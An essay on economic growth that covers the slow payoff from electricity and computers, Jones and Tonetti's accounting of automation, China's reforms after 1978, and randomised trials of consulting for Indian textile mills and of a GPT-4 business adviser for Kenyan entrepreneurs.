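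Electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and took roughly another twenty years to reach half. David credited the motors with about half of the jump in manufacturing productivity growth in the 1920s, some forty years after the first power stations opened. In testimony to the US Senate Banking Committee, Rinehart (2026) dates the end of the transition to the 1940s and quotes David's description of it as "a long-delayed and far from automatic business".

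Computers needed a similar set of further inventions. Jones lists spreadsheets, word processors and databases among them in a talk written up in survival8's *AI And Our Economic Future* (2026). A firm that bought a computer in 1975 and used it to print the same paper forms a little faster was much like a factory with one big motor on the old shaft.

The argument that gains are merely delayed is hard to refute while people are still waiting for them. David at least predicted that the productivity gains from computers would eventually arrive.

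### The burst of 1995 to 2004

Output per hour in American business grew by about 3 per cent a year between about 1995 and 2004, twice the rate of the previous two decades, before slowing again. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, economists at the Federal Reserve, estimated in 2000 that information technology accounted for about two thirds of the acceleration in the late 1990s. Some of that contribution came from making computers and chips more efficiently, and the rest came from the industries that bought them.

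After 2004, growth in output per hour fell back to around 1.5 per cent. Nine years of growth at 3 per cent instead of 1.5 leaves output per hour about 14 per cent higher. This was a substantial gain in the level of productivity, but the growth rate did not rise permanently.

Computers kept improving rapidly after the burst ended in the mid-2000s. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, tracked the cost of computation through new types of chip and the move to cloud computing, and found that it kept falling rapidly after that point. The decline did slow from the mid-2010s, but that was about ten years too late to explain the end of the burst.

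The price of computation kept falling at its old pace while the economy responded less and less. Weak links would explain this well. A retailer that puts its stock records on a computer and reorganises its warehouses around them gains a lot, but only once. A processor ten times as fast then helps it little, because lorries still take just as long to reach the shops.

The share of income that goes to computers fits this account. Jones and Tonetti report that it rose from around 3.7 per cent to 4.3 per cent of value added in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 per cent. When σ is below 1, cheaper computing pushes the share down, while giving computers new tasks pushes it up. The new tasks seem to have had the larger effect in the late 1990s and the falling price after 2000. (Firms also bought a good deal of equipment in the dot-com boom that they turned out not to need, so part of the rise may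 have been waste.)

### Tasks for machines and tasks for people

Jones and Tonetti try to measure how much of US economic growth since 1950 came from handing new tasks to machines, including machines other than computers.

Their economy has a fixed list of tasks, every one of them essential. An invention is a new way to do an old task. Farmers have always had to till the soil, for instance, but they used to do it by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a tractor that steers by satellite. Either capital or labour can do a task:

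amount of task i = m_i × K_i + h_i × L_i

K_i is the capital and L_i the labour that firms put into task i. m_i is the amount of the task that one unit of capital completes, and h_i is the amount that an hour of labour completes. Within a task, a machine can replace a person completely. The assumed σ between tasks is 0.3. Z multiplies total output and covers everything else that affects productivity, such as better products or a worse allocation of resources.

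A firm uses a machine for task i when

m_i/r ≥ h_i/w

where r is the cost of renting a unit of capital and w is the hourly wage. Each side is the amount of the task that a dollar buys.

Suppose a payroll clerk earns $20 an hour and prepares ten payslips an hour, so each payslip costs $2. A machine that rents for $100 an hour and prints 40 payslips an hour is not yet worth using, because each payslip would cost $2.50. When engineers improve the machine so that it prints 50 an hour, its payslips also cost $2, and the firm switches.

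Switching from a clerk to a machine saves nothing at first, because a payslip costs $2 both before and after. This is why Jones and Tonetti find that automating a task adds nothing to total factor productivity at the moment of the switch. The gain comes later, as the machine improves. If it improves by 10 per cent a year, then after ten years it prints 130 payslips an hour at 77 cents each, while a clerk would probably still prepare about ten.

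By one definition, then, automation has contributed nothing to growth. Jones and Tonetti compare this with asking how much growth comes from new firms. Google contributed very little in its first year and an enormous amount since, so the answer depends on how long we count it as new.

The result also requires machines to improve smoothly. If the first payroll machine on the market had printed 200 payslips an hour, the switch would have immediately cut the cost from $2 to 50 cents and raised productivity.

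### Splitting up productivity growth

Since switching adds nothing, TFP growth is an average of how fast machines improve at their tasks and how fast people improve at theirs, weighted by cost shares, plus growth from other sources. The two cost shares add up to 1, so Jones and Tonetti can rearrange this as

TFP growth = (z + g_h) + s_K × (g_m − g_h)

Here g_m is the average yearly improvement of machines at the tasks they do, g_h is the improvement of people at theirs, z is the growth of Z, and s_K is capital's share of costs. The first bracket is the growth that would remain if machines improved no faster than people. The second part is the extra growth from machines improving faster, which is proportional to the share of costs that firms spend on machines.

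Official statistics include TFP growth and the cost shares, but not how fast people get better at tasks that have not been automated, so Jones and Tonetti have to infer that rate.

They begin with labour productivity, adjusted for changes in labour's share of income, which grew by 2.3 per cent a year in the private business sector between 1950 and 2023. Some of that growth comes from workers changing tasks rather than getting better at them. When machines take over payroll, for example, the former clerks can move to tasks that still need people, where extra workers are valuable because those tasks are weak links. In the model, this adds x/(1 − σ) to annual labour productivity growth, where x is the automation rate, the fraction of the remaining human tasks that machines take over in a year.

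Jones and Tonetti put x at 1.7 per cent. Dividing by 0.7 gives 2.4 points, slightly more than 2.3, so the baseline is about −0.1 per cent a year. TFP grew by 1.2 per cent, so the machines' extra improvement must account for 1.3 points. Dividing that by capital's share of 0.35 gives a gap between machines and people of 3.6 points a year, allowing for rounding.

A baseline of about zero implies that people have hardly improved at any given task in seventy years, unless some other source of productivity growth was strongly negative. This is more plausible than it sounds, because the official figures already remove the effect of longer schooling. Jones and Tonetti ask how much better today's graduates would be than those of 1950 at inverting a matrix or writing an essay without a computer, and the difference is probably small.

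The calculation also assumes that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first. Jones and Tonetti defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that work people find hard, such as long calculations, is often easy for machines, while things people find easy, such as walking and seeing, are often hard for them. If the assumption holds, the baseline is at most −0.1 and the gap is at least 3.6. If firms mostly automated tasks that took little labour, neither limit would hold.

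### Freezing automation in 1950

Jones and Tonetti then imagine that machines had kept improving after 1950 but had taken over no new tasks. Engineers could have built faster adding machines, but nobody would have used a machine to book a flight.

In that world, cost disease would have eliminated at least 87 per cent of the private business sector's TFP growth up to 2023. As the automated tasks became cheap, capital's share of costs would have fallen almost to nothing, whereas it was actually 42 per cent in 2023. The gap of 3.6 points would still exist, but it would apply to a tiny part of the economy.

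| Sector | TFP growth, % a year | Machines' lead over people, points a year (at least) | TFP growth lost by freezing automation (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private business, from 1950 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 87% |
| Agriculture, from 1950 | 3.3 | 3.2 | 28% |
| Computers and electronics, from 1987 | 12.8 | 9.5 | 20% |
| Motor vehicles, from 1987 | 1.7 | 5.5 | 57% |
| Retail trade, from 1987 | 1.7 | 8.5 | 50% |
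| Software and publishing, from 1987 | 1.8 | 3.8 | 50% |

The figures for single industries are lower partly because the freeze starts in 1987 for most of them, which leaves less time for the loss to build up. In computers, the baseline alone may be as high as 9 per cent a year, so the industry would have grown quickly under either assumption.

The experiment unrealistically assumes that machines would have improved just as fast if nobody could have put them to new uses. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that research would presumably have changed direction. Chip makers spent billions on better processors because they expected people to find new uses for them. With automation frozen, machines would probably have improved more slowly, and the loss would have been larger than estimated.

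If the result is even roughly right, computing contributed to growth mainly because people found more work that arithmetic could do, such as typesetting, routing telephone calls and keeping track of stock, rather than because arithmetic became a trillion times cheaper. The range of such work grew far more slowly than the price of arithmetic fell.

### How much the numbers can bear

The automation rate is the weakest part of the accounting. Jones and Tonetti considered hiring research assistants to review the literature on each industry, but used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool instead. They asked it to list at least 100 essential tasks in each sector that people could in principle do and that existed in both 1950 and the present. They then asked what percentage of each task machines did in each decade, and took a simple average. The resulting estimate for private business rises from 33 per cent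 in 1950 to 81 per cent in 2023.

Nobody has checked these percentages against an independent count, and the prompts look rather hasty. The motor vehicles prompt includes an instruction to consider "the fraction of farms" that have automated a task, evidently left over from the agriculture prompt. In a January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti themselves called the ChatGPT estimate the key "weak link" in their results.

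Their March draft tests what happens to the private business figures under other assumptions:

| Assumption | Baseline, % a year (at most) | Machines' lead, points a year (at least) | TFP growth lost by freezing automation in 1950 (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.3 | −0.1 | 3.6 | 87% |
| σ = 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 57% |
| σ = 0.5 | −0.9 | 6.2 | 134% |
| σ = 0.3, automation rate halved | 1.1 | 0.1 | not given |

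If σ is 0.5, a value some studies of capital and labour support, productivity would have fallen over seventy years without further automation. The baseline of −0.9 would also mean that people, or the economy's other sources of productivity, got steadily worse. That is hard to believe, which suggests that either σ is lower than 0.5 or the automation rate is too high.

Halving the automation rate weakens the result far more. The effect of moving workers to fewer tasks drops from 2.4 points to 1.2, the baseline rises to 1.1 per cent, and almost no TFP growth is left to attribute to machines. Their lead over people shrinks from 3.6 points to 0.1. No sector keeps a lead of 3 points, and in software the lead turns negative, which would mean that programmers improved faster than machines.

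Half the rate is not an extreme assumption. Starting from 33 per cent in 1950, machines would have done about 64 per cent of the tasks in 2023 instead of 81. A human or machine going down a list and guessing percentages probably could not reliably tell those two economies apart.

The headline numbers have also changed. In January the lead was at least 5 points and a freeze in 1950 removed essentially all TFP growth. By late March the lead was at least 3 points and the freeze removed 87 per cent of TFP growth. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a February seminar by Jones and Tonetti, puts automation's share of past growth at "around half", though this may refer to a different calculation.

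Jones and Tonetti seem to have lowered σ since then. In July, Bayesian Investor gave their value as 0.2, with an automation rate of about 2 per cent a year. Conversable Economist reports from Jones's journal article that automating half of all inputs yields a 19 per cent gain, which also matches the ceiling formula at σ = 0.2. The change should make little difference here, since the same arithmetic with σ at 0.2 and an automation rate between 1.7 and 2 per cent gives machines a lead of about 3 to 4 points.

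It seems safe to conclude that machines have improved faster than people at the tasks they do, and that most of the benefit depended on giving machines new tasks. The 87 per cent figure is much less certain.

### What computers left to people

For most of their history, computers could do only what programmers could write down as rules. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) credits David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane with showing in 2003 that computers therefore affected routine and non-routine work differently. Computers could handle payroll because it follows rules, but deciding whether a customer's excuse is believable mostly doesn't, so people kept doing that, as well as checking whether the computer's answers made sense.

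AI systems learn from examples, so they can attempt work that nobody knows how to write down as instructions. To take Jones's example, they can choose which matrix to invert and check the result. In the accounting above, AI can therefore raise the automation rate as well as improve machines at tasks they already do. Past growth depended mostly on machines taking on new tasks, so an AI that took over judgement and checking would be worth much more than another thousandfold fall in the price of arithmetic.

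Bayesian Investor argues that AI crossed a threshold of general-purpose learning about a decade ago, and notes that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect. This is a fair objection to treating 1.7 per cent a year as permanent, but it does not establish what the new rate is.

AI may also violate the assumption of smooth improvement. A program might be useless at a task one year and both better and far cheaper than an expert the next, just as the payroll machine prints 200 slips an hour from the day it arrives. Firms that adopt such a program gain at once. The historical accounting leaves out these jumps, so it could understate the early gains from AI even if all its numbers were correct.

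People may, however, keep some of the checking for a long time. Suppose a report takes ten hours to write and one hour to check. If AI does all the writing but a person still has to check it, that person can handle at most eleven times as many reports. That is a large gain for one office, but across an economy checking would soon become the bottleneck, and people would still do some of it because the law requires them to.

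Radiology is one such case. Jones recalls that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 2016 that hospitals stop training radiologists, because AI would soon read scans better. There are now more radiologists than in 2016, and they earn more. According to survival8's account of the talk, they still advise on surgery, talk to other doctors and double-check the hardest scans. Jones expects drivers to fare worse, since a self-driving car takes over nearly the whole job. It isn't clear how long radiologists' remaining tasks will be beyond AI's abilities. AI is much closer to being able to discuss a scan with a surgeon than it was in 2016, and licensing probably protects some of the other tasks.

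David's delay should apply to AI too, though perhaps in a milder form. The *'tech economics' directory* kept by the writer Gwern Branwen argues that existing companies are so used to being built around people that they have to be rethought before automation pays off. Until then they use things like "robotic process automation", software that clicks through screens designed for human clerks, much as factories first used electric motors to turn their old shafts.

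But an office that adopts AI already has the computers and the network, and it does not need a new building. AI can also write much of the software that a reorganisation requires. Jones gives fifty years as the time both electricity and computers took to change the economy. That therefore seems too long for office work, but it is a more reasonable guide for factories, hospitals and anything else with expensive equipment to replace.

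The income share of computers could give an early indication of AI's effect on the economy. If AI mostly makes existing computer tasks cheaper, the share should keep falling, as it has since 2000. If AI takes on new tasks faster than computing gets cheaper, the share should rise, as it did in the late 1990s. However, a shortage of chips would also raise it, so a rise in the first few years would be hard to interpret.

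## China after 1978: growth from changed institutions

In China after 1978, the rules changed before the technology did, whereas American firms bought computers under laws that stayed much the same. The Chinese government let people farm, trade and run businesses in ways it had previously banned, and most of the technology they then adopted already existed abroad.

In 1978 real income per person in China was one fortieth of the American level and one tenth of Brazil's, according to *Understanding China's Growth* (Zhu 2012). Mao Zedong had died two years earlier, and Deng Xiaoping was becoming the country's leader. The Kiel Centre for Globalization (2022) reports that the economy then grew by 9.5 per cent a year until 2018. At that rate, output multiplies by about 38 over the 40 years.

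The official figures may exaggerate growth. *How fast did China grow?* (Marginal Revolution, 2004) summarises work by the economist Alwyn Young, who found that Chinese firms understated inflation, which added 2.5 percentage points a year to reported growth outside farming. Taking 2.5 points off the whole economy's growth for all forty years is surely too much, but it still leaves growth of 7 per cent a year and a fifteenfold increase.

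### Household farming

Before the reforms, 20 to 30 neighbouring households farmed together as a "production team". Members earned work points for each job, and at the end of the year the team divided its income according to the points. Lin (1996), in *Agricultural Development and Reform in China*, explains why this gave people little reason to work hard. Suppose a family in a team of 25 households weeds more carefully and adds 100 yuan to the harvest. If the team leader notices, the family gets more points and a larger share of the team's whole income. If not, it gets only about 4 yuan of the extra 100. Leaders usually couldn't notice, because the work was spread over many fields and months, and the weather hid the effect of careful weeding.

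China's grain output grew by only 2.4 per cent a year between 1952 and 1978, barely faster than the population, even though farmers had adopted better technology. By the end of the 1970s modern dwarf varieties had replaced about 80 per cent of the traditional rice and wheat, and farmers were using more fertiliser and powered irrigation.

In late 1978 some villagers in Anhui and Sichuan provinces secretly divided the land among households. Each household owed the state a quota of crops and could keep or sell the rest. This was illegal, but provincial leaders let it spread instead of punishing the villagers (Zhu 2024, *China's Productivity Challenge*). About 1 per cent of production teams had switched to household farming by the end of 1979, and 98 per cent by the end of 1983 (Sun and Chen, *Measuring the Effects of Decollectivization on China's Agricultural Growth*). Farm output grew by 2.9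 per cent a year from 1952 to 1978 and by 7.7 per cent a year from 1978 to 1984.

The timing suggests that household farming raised output, but other changes could have raised it too. In 1979 the state raised the price it paid for crops sold above the quota by 40.7 per cent, and farmers got much more fertiliser over the following years. To separate these causes, Lin (1992), in *Rural Reforms and Agricultural Growth in China*, compared provinces that switched to household farming at different times. Using data on 28 provinces from 1970 to 1987, Lin estimated how crop output depended on land, labour, machinery, fertiliser and the share of teams that had switched. Separate terms for each province and each year controlled for lasting differences between provinces, such as soil quality, and for anything that affected all provinces alike in a given year.

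Lin's estimate implies that switching completely to household farming raised a province's crop output by about 21 per cent with the same inputs. Crop output rose by 42.2 per cent between 1978 and 1984, and Lin credits household farming with about half of that increase. Higher prices also raised output, mainly because they led farmers to use more inputs.

Lin's estimate has a timing problem, though, because he counted the teams that had switched by the end of each year, when that year's crops were already in. Xu used the previous year's count instead, in a 2012 dissertation that Sun and Chen discuss, and the effect was no longer statistically significant. Sun and Chen also used the previous year's count but found a larger effect than Lin did, about 31 per cent. They treated bad weather in one year as a partly random cause of switching, since drought and floods pushed provinces into household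 farming.

To get this result, Sun and Chen had to drop the terms for each year. Nearly all provinces switched to household farming within the same few years, so the year alone explains 93 per cent of the variation in household farming, and including the year terms leaves little variation from which to estimate its effect. Without them, the estimate may include the effect of anything else that improved farming across the country. Sun and Chen control for prices, fertiliser and irrigation, but not for better seeds. Huang and Rozelle, whose work they review, attribute nearly 40 per cent of the growth in rice yields to new technology and 30 per cent to the change in institutions.

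Most other estimates of household farming's contribution to growth are lower than Lin's, and a quarter to a half of the growth seems reasonable. That is still a remarkable share for a change that required no invention. It was also a one-time gain, as Lin stresses. Grain output stalled once everyone had switched, and didn't regain its 1984 peak until 1989.

### Firms, trade and migration

About 70 per cent of Chinese workers farmed in the late 1970s. As farms became more productive, many workers left for township and village enterprises, rural firms that local governments often owned but that had to compete for customers. From 1980 the government also opened special economic zones on the coast, such as Shenzhen, where foreign investors faced lower taxes and looser rules.

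The new firms took business from state-owned ones. In 1992 the city of Zhucheng audited 150 of its enterprises and found 103 losing money. Its mayor, Chen Guang, sold most of the city's firms to their own staff, which made many of them profitable. Four years later the central government sent investigators, decided that he might be right, and began selling or closing small state firms across the country, Zhu writes. Private firms grew even though banks favoured their state-owned rivals. *Growing Like China* (Song, Storesletten and Zilibotti, 2011) models private firms as growing by reinvesting their own savings and gradually displacing less productive state firms that survive on easy credit.

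Zhu collects estimates of how much several of these changes added to productivity:

| Change | Period | Contribution to productivity growth |
|---|---|---|
| Better farming, and workers leaving farms | 1978–2007 | 1.5 points a year |
| Selling, closing and restructuring state firms | 1998–2007 | About a fifth of the total |
| Lower barriers to trade between provinces | 2000–2005 | 2 points a year |
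| Lower barriers to foreign trade | 2000–2005 | Under 1 point a year |
| Fewer obstacles to moving within China | 2000–2005 | 1.1 points a year |

Foreign trade matters less here than its reputation would suggest, although the estimate leaves out what Chinese firms learned from foreign customers and competitors.

In Zhu's calculations with Solow's standard growth model, China's growth between 1990 and 2007 depended more on TFP growth than on the rise in investment. Many people credit heavy investment, and New America's *The Future of Chinese Growth* (2011) divides the growth since 1980 into three bursts, each with rapid growth in investment. GDP grew by 9.5 per cent a year between 1990 and 2007. Zhu found that if the investment rate had stayed at its 1990 level, growth would have been 8.5 per cent, or about 7.9 per cent with employment constant as well. With no TFP growth, it would have been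 only 3.5 per cent, even with the rise in investment.

So TFP accounts for 6 of the 9.5 points of growth, although TFP itself grew by 4.5 per cent a year. The extra 1.5 points come from machines and buildings that China could afford because higher productivity had raised its income. Ordinary growth accounting credits those points to capital, which makes productivity's share a little under half. Crediting them to TFP makes it nearly two thirds.

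Schooling is a rival explanation. *The Contribution of Human Capital to China's Economic Growth* attributes 38.1 per cent of growth from 1978 to 2008 to human capital, the skills and knowledge of workers, which leaves less for TFP. Young also named better education, more people in work and the movement out of farming as the main causes of growth. Some of this disagreement comes from describing the same change differently. When a farmer's daughter takes a job in a Shenzhen factory, Young attributes the growth to her leaving farming, while Zhu attributes it to the relaxed migration rules that let her go.

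China's TFP growth fell from over 4 per cent a year before 2007 to about 1 per cent over the next fifteen years. Zhu blames a return to central direction, with fewer reforms from below and more subsidies for favoured industries. Growth also tends to slow when a country has less left to copy, but this can hardly explain all of the slowdown, because China's average income was only about a fifth of the American level around 2012.

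### Institutions or education first

The economic historian Douglass North called institutions the rules of the game in a society. He argued that people invest, study and invent when the rules let them keep enough of the gains. He therefore saw investment and invention as part of growth, and the rules as its deeper cause. His claim is hard to test because rich countries can also afford better courts and more honest officials.

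Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson tried to get around this problem in *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (2001). They argued that Europeans settled and protected property in colonies where they could survive, and elsewhere built institutions to extract wealth. Early settlers' death rates should affect incomes today only through institutions, so differences in those rates can reveal the effect of institutions. They found a very large effect across 64 former colonies. However, the historical death rates are questionable. The economist David Albouy later pointed out that the paper had assigned 36 of the 64 countries a rate from another country.

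In *Do Institutions Cause Growth?* (2004), Edward Glaeser and colleagues raised a deeper objection, that settlers brought their education as well as their laws. They also found that a country's schooling in 1960 predicted its later growth, while limits on its rulers' power did not. They argued that poor countries often escape poverty under dictators who choose good policies, and improve their political institutions later. But governments that protect property may also build schools, so schooling could be a proxy for property protection.

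Acemoglu, Gallego and Robinson (2014), in *Institutions, Human Capital and Development*, replied by looking only at differences in education that had historical causes, such as where Protestant missionaries had worked. The effect of institutions persisted, while the effect of education shrank a great deal. They also note that some earlier comparisons between countries imply returns to education 4 to 5 times as large as those in studies of individual wages. That makes the earlier figures suspicious. They could still be right, because wages don't include whatever an educated person adds to the productivity of others.

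Both sides can cite China as evidence. It became much richer under a ruling party that accepted few limits on its power, as Glaeser and colleagues would expect. But the farmers who brought in the 1984 harvest were mostly the same people, with the same schooling, as in 1978, while the rules about who kept the crop had changed. Chinese farming is better evidence about the effects of such specific rules than a comparison of 64 countries. It is weaker evidence about courts and constitutions. Schooling also mattered later, because factories would have found it much harder to grow with a workforce that couldn't read.

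### Catching up and clean water

In the 2024 interview, Patel cited China as a counterexample to Cowen's argument about bottlenecks. He asked where the bottlenecks were when Deng took over, if China could grow by 10 per cent a year for decades. Cowen replied that China had started from an income of about $200 a head and is still only a middle-income country, a little ahead of Mexico.

China's growth supports Patel's point about physical limits. The country built the roads, power plants and factories needed to grow by nearly 10 per cent a year, so the need to pour concrete and train workers does not hold every economy to 2 per cent growth. But this was catch-up growth, in which a poorer country grows fast by adopting methods already in use elsewhere. A country that already uses the best methods cannot grow this way. Huawei, for example, now a telecommunications giant, started in 1987 as a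 sales agent for a Hong Kong company's telephone switchboards. It later made its own, sold them first in rural areas, and hired IBM in 1999 to teach it how to manage research.

AI could change that if it produced better designs much faster than firms could adopt them. Rich countries would then have a backlog of unused methods, as China did in 1978, and might grow in a similar way. The comparison is imperfect because China copied products already tested and sold elsewhere, while firms would have to try out an AI's new designs. And even with its backlog and hundreds of millions of farmers to move into better jobs, China averaged growth of about 10 per cent, half the rate Patel had asked Cowen about, so its record makes 10 per cent look possible but gives little support to forecasts of 20 or 30.

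Cowen's own example was clean water in sub-Saharan Africa. People have known how to filter and chlorinate water for more than a century, but a working supply also needs money for pipes, someone to collect the fees, and a utility that spends them on repairs. The example is good evidence that it isn't enough for knowledge to exist somewhere in the world. It is weaker evidence about AI, because a district may have very few competent water engineers even if the world has plenty, and a cheap AI system could advise every district at once. Chinese farming before 1978 supports Cowen better, since farmers were already planting the improved seeds.

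### What cheap intelligence could have added

If China had had very capable AI in 1975, the technology would surely have helped firms like Huawei, which spent years on reverse engineering and trial and error. It might even have helped the production teams. In Lin's account, work points fail because people's work is hard to monitor. With perfect monitoring, they would give strong incentives. Cameras and software that tracked each family's weeding could therefore have replaced some of the reform, although the same officials would still have set the quotas and prices.

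Better policy advice would probably have added less. After the famine of 1959 to 1961, in which an estimated 30 million people died, many villages, especially in Anhui, went back to household farming, and their harvests soon recovered. The government then banned the practice as capitalist and punished the people responsible. China therefore had the idea and some evidence for it well over a decade before the reform, but its leaders would not allow it.

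Reforms also need the consent of people who could block them, and clever design can sometimes help win it. Farmers still had to deliver their quotas after 1978, so city workers kept their cheap rations while the countryside changed. In Zhucheng, many of the people who had the most to fear from a firm's sale became its owners. An AI system might find more bargains of this kind, but someone with power would still have to accept them.

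AI would have had a harder time making the government's promises credible. A farmer who may lose a field next year has little reason to improve its soil. Household contracts originally ran for fifteen years, and in 1993 the government allowed them to be extended by another thirty. AI could have drafted those contracts in seconds, but it couldn't have stopped the government from breaking them, and farmers had reason to doubt the government because they had seen it ban household plots before.

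Successful companies faced a similar risk. Zhenhua Port Machinery, founded in 1992, learned to build cranes by taking foreign ones apart, and by 2008 it had 70 per cent of the world market for port machinery. The next year it merged with a struggling state firm and came under state control. The government encouraged it to move into offshore oil, and it built four drilling platforms, financed by cheap loans and new shares. When Zhu wrote in 2024, two were still unsold, and most of the crane profits were going to cover the losses.

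## Indian textile mills and Kenyan small firms: what free advice achieved

China's government changed the rules for a whole country. Economists have also tried giving individual firms free expert advice while laws and markets stayed the same. One team sent consultants into large textile mills in India, and another gave small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser on their phones. Both teams chose at random who got the help, so any clear difference afterwards between those who got it and those who didn't should be due to the help.

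### Consultants in the weaving sheds

For *Does Management Matter?* (2013), Bloom, Eifert and colleagues worked with 17 family firms near Mumbai that wove cotton cloth and typically had a few hundred employees. They had approached 66 firms, but most did not want to commit their managers' time, even for free consulting.

The consultants looked for 38 practices that are routine in well-run factories elsewhere, such as recording every defect by type, servicing looms on a schedule and keeping count of the yarn in the storeroom. At the start, the mills used about a quarter of them. All the plants, including the controls, got a month of diagnosis and a list of recommendations. The consultants then stayed in the treated plants for four more months to help managers carry out the recommendations. Treated plants went from 26 per cent of the practices to 63 per cent, while the controls gained about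 12 percentage points. Because both groups received the advice, the trial mostly measures the value of help in carrying it out.

Productivity in the treated plants rose by 17 per cent in the first year, relative to the control plants. Defects fell by roughly 40 per cent, so fewer people were needed to mend faulty cloth, and inventories fell by about a fifth. The consulting would have cost about $250,000 per plant at market rates, and Bloom and colleagues estimate that it raised yearly profits by over $300,000. Within three years it had also led the treated firms to open more plants.

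The productivity gain was probably real, but its size is uncertain. Seventeen firms is a small sample, and Bloom and colleagues put the gain at 11 per cent in a 2011 working paper on the same trial.

Even an 11 per cent gain is some evidence against Cowen's view that growth depends on the best people and institutions, because these badly run firms improved a lot under the same owners and laws. But the consultants brought persistence as well as intelligence, and Cowen thinks that combination is scarce. The gain also happened only once, like the one from household farming in China.

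### Why the mills had not improved on their own

Bloom and colleagues mainly blame a lack of information. Owners had never heard of some of the practices. They knew about others, such as measuring defects, but doubted that these would be profitable, often because their cloth was no worse than their neighbours'. The NBER's *Does Management Matter?*, a digest of the working paper, also reports that owners did not appreciate how much these methods could improve performance.

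Competition had not closed the badly run mills, because the owners' limited time kept well-run mills from growing enough to displace them. Members of the owning family made nearly all important decisions themselves because they feared that outside managers would steal from them, and Indian courts were too slow to be much of a deterrent. A firm could therefore expand only as far as trusted relatives could supervise it, and the number of men in the family predicted its size better than the quality of its management did.

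The consultants loosened this limit slightly. In the working paper, Bloom and colleagues report that owners of treated plants delegated more decisions, because better records let them see what their managers were doing.

Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues returned to the plants nine years after the trial began (*Do Management Interventions Last?*, 2020). The treated plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, but still used many more than the control plants. Two of the most common reasons for dropping a practice were that a manager had left and that the directors had no time for it. Innovation Growth Lab, which catalogues trials of business support, reports that looms per employee had risen by 26.7 per cent after plants cut their staff by about a quarter.

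Many of the practices had spread to other plants owned by the same firms, but few had reached the other firms in the study. A cheap AI adviser could help spread them by describing the same methods to every mill at once. It could also show new managers how the defect records work. It would do less to relieve the shortage of directors' time unless they let it make some of their decisions.

### An AI adviser on WhatsApp

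In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) tested advice that cost almost nothing to supply. They recruited 640 Kenyan business owners through Facebook advertisements. The typical owner was 26 and had been in business for a year, running something like a shop, a poultry farm or a food stall. In the second half of 2023, half the owners got unlimited use of a WhatsApp adviser built on GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March. The other half got links to business guides, which hardly anyone seems to have used.

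The researchers instructed the adviser to answer each question with three to five practical suggestions suited to a Kenyan business with little money. Owners could type a number to get more detail on a suggestion. They received an average of nearly 24 suggestions each, though the median was much lower.

The researchers combined the owners' reports of weekly and monthly revenue and profit into one index. They measured effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely firms differ. They had also planned in advance to compare owners whose businesses were doing better than the median before the trial with those whose businesses were doing worse.

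| Group | Effect of the adviser, standard deviations | 95% confidence interval | Approximate change in revenue or profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All owners | +0.05 | −0.06 to 0.16 | No clear change |
| Weaker half | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 | −8% |
| Stronger half | +0.19 | −0.02 to 0.38 | +15% |

The journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports a loss of nearly 10 per cent for weaker firms and says that stronger firms "may have benefited by over 15%". The "may" is justified because the interval for stronger firms includes zero. The evidence that the adviser hurt weaker firms is better than the evidence that it helped stronger ones. All these results cover only about two and a half months, which may be too short for investments such as advertising to pay off.

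### Same suggestions, different choices

Weaker and stronger owners asked similar questions and got similar answers, but they did different things next. The researchers trained a statistical model to predict from the questions whether an owner was in the weaker or stronger half, and it was right 49 per cent of the time, no better than chance.

Weaker owners more often turned to discounts and advertising. Otis and colleagues report in an appendix that 41 per cent of weaker owners without the adviser mentioned one or the other when describing recent changes to their business, and that the adviser raised this share by about 12 percentage points. Stronger owners tended to pick ideas that fitted their own business. One with an internet café began renting out gaming accessories, and another found a power source to use during blackouts.

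A discount can badly hurt a small shop. If the shop buys soap for 80 shillings and sells it for 100, a 10 per cent discount halves its margin, so it has to sell twice as much soap to earn the same profit.

More advice does not help someone who cannot tell good suggestions from bad. Suppose half of an adviser's suggestions would raise profit by 10 per cent and the other half would lower it by 10 per cent. On average, an owner who picks one at random gains nothing, while one who picks well four times out of five gains 6 per cent. But the weaker Kenyan owners did worse with advice than without it. Perhaps the bad suggestions were easier to carry out, since an owner can cut prices immediately but needs money to buy gaming accessories. The trial cannot separate the effects of poor judgement from those of a shortage of cash.

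Otis and colleagues also reached their explanation after seeing the results. In the first version of the paper, they wrote that weaker owners did worse because they asked for help with harder problems. They dropped this idea when they analyzed the data further and found no clear difference between the questions weaker and stronger owners asked. The explanation based on choice fits the evidence better, but it still needs to be tested separately.

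Other trials found the opposite pattern. *AI for social good*, Marsheck's overview for the research network J-PAL, describes customer support agents who got suggested replies from a chatbot. The less skilled agents gained most, and the highly skilled ones did slightly worse. The results differ partly because an agent can send a good reply as it stands, while a shopkeeper with a list of business ideas still has most of the work to do.

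The Indian consultants walked around each plant, chose the changes that suited it and stayed for months to see them through, so the owner's ability to judge advice mattered less. GPT-4's only information about a Kenyan firm was what its owner typed, and the owners' questions averaged about 14 words.

### Trials with newer models

GPT-4 is an old model, so the Kenyan result may be a poor guide to what an AI adviser built in late 2026 would achieve. Researchers are testing AI help for small businesses in trials in Uganda and Tanzania, but they have not yet reported results from either.

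*Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) reports an experiment with 515 fast-growing startups. According to *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, every firm got access to frontier models, credits to pay for them and technical training. The treated firms also studied cases of companies that had reorganised their work around AI, while the control firms attended workshops on general business practice.

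The treated firms found 44 per cent more uses for AI and completed 12 per cent more tasks. Their revenue was 1.9 times that of the controls, although they employed no more people and sought 39.5 per cent less outside capital. That is a very large effect for a few case studies to have had. But startups often have very little revenue, and the gains were largest in the top tenth of firms, so a few successful firms may account for much of the difference.

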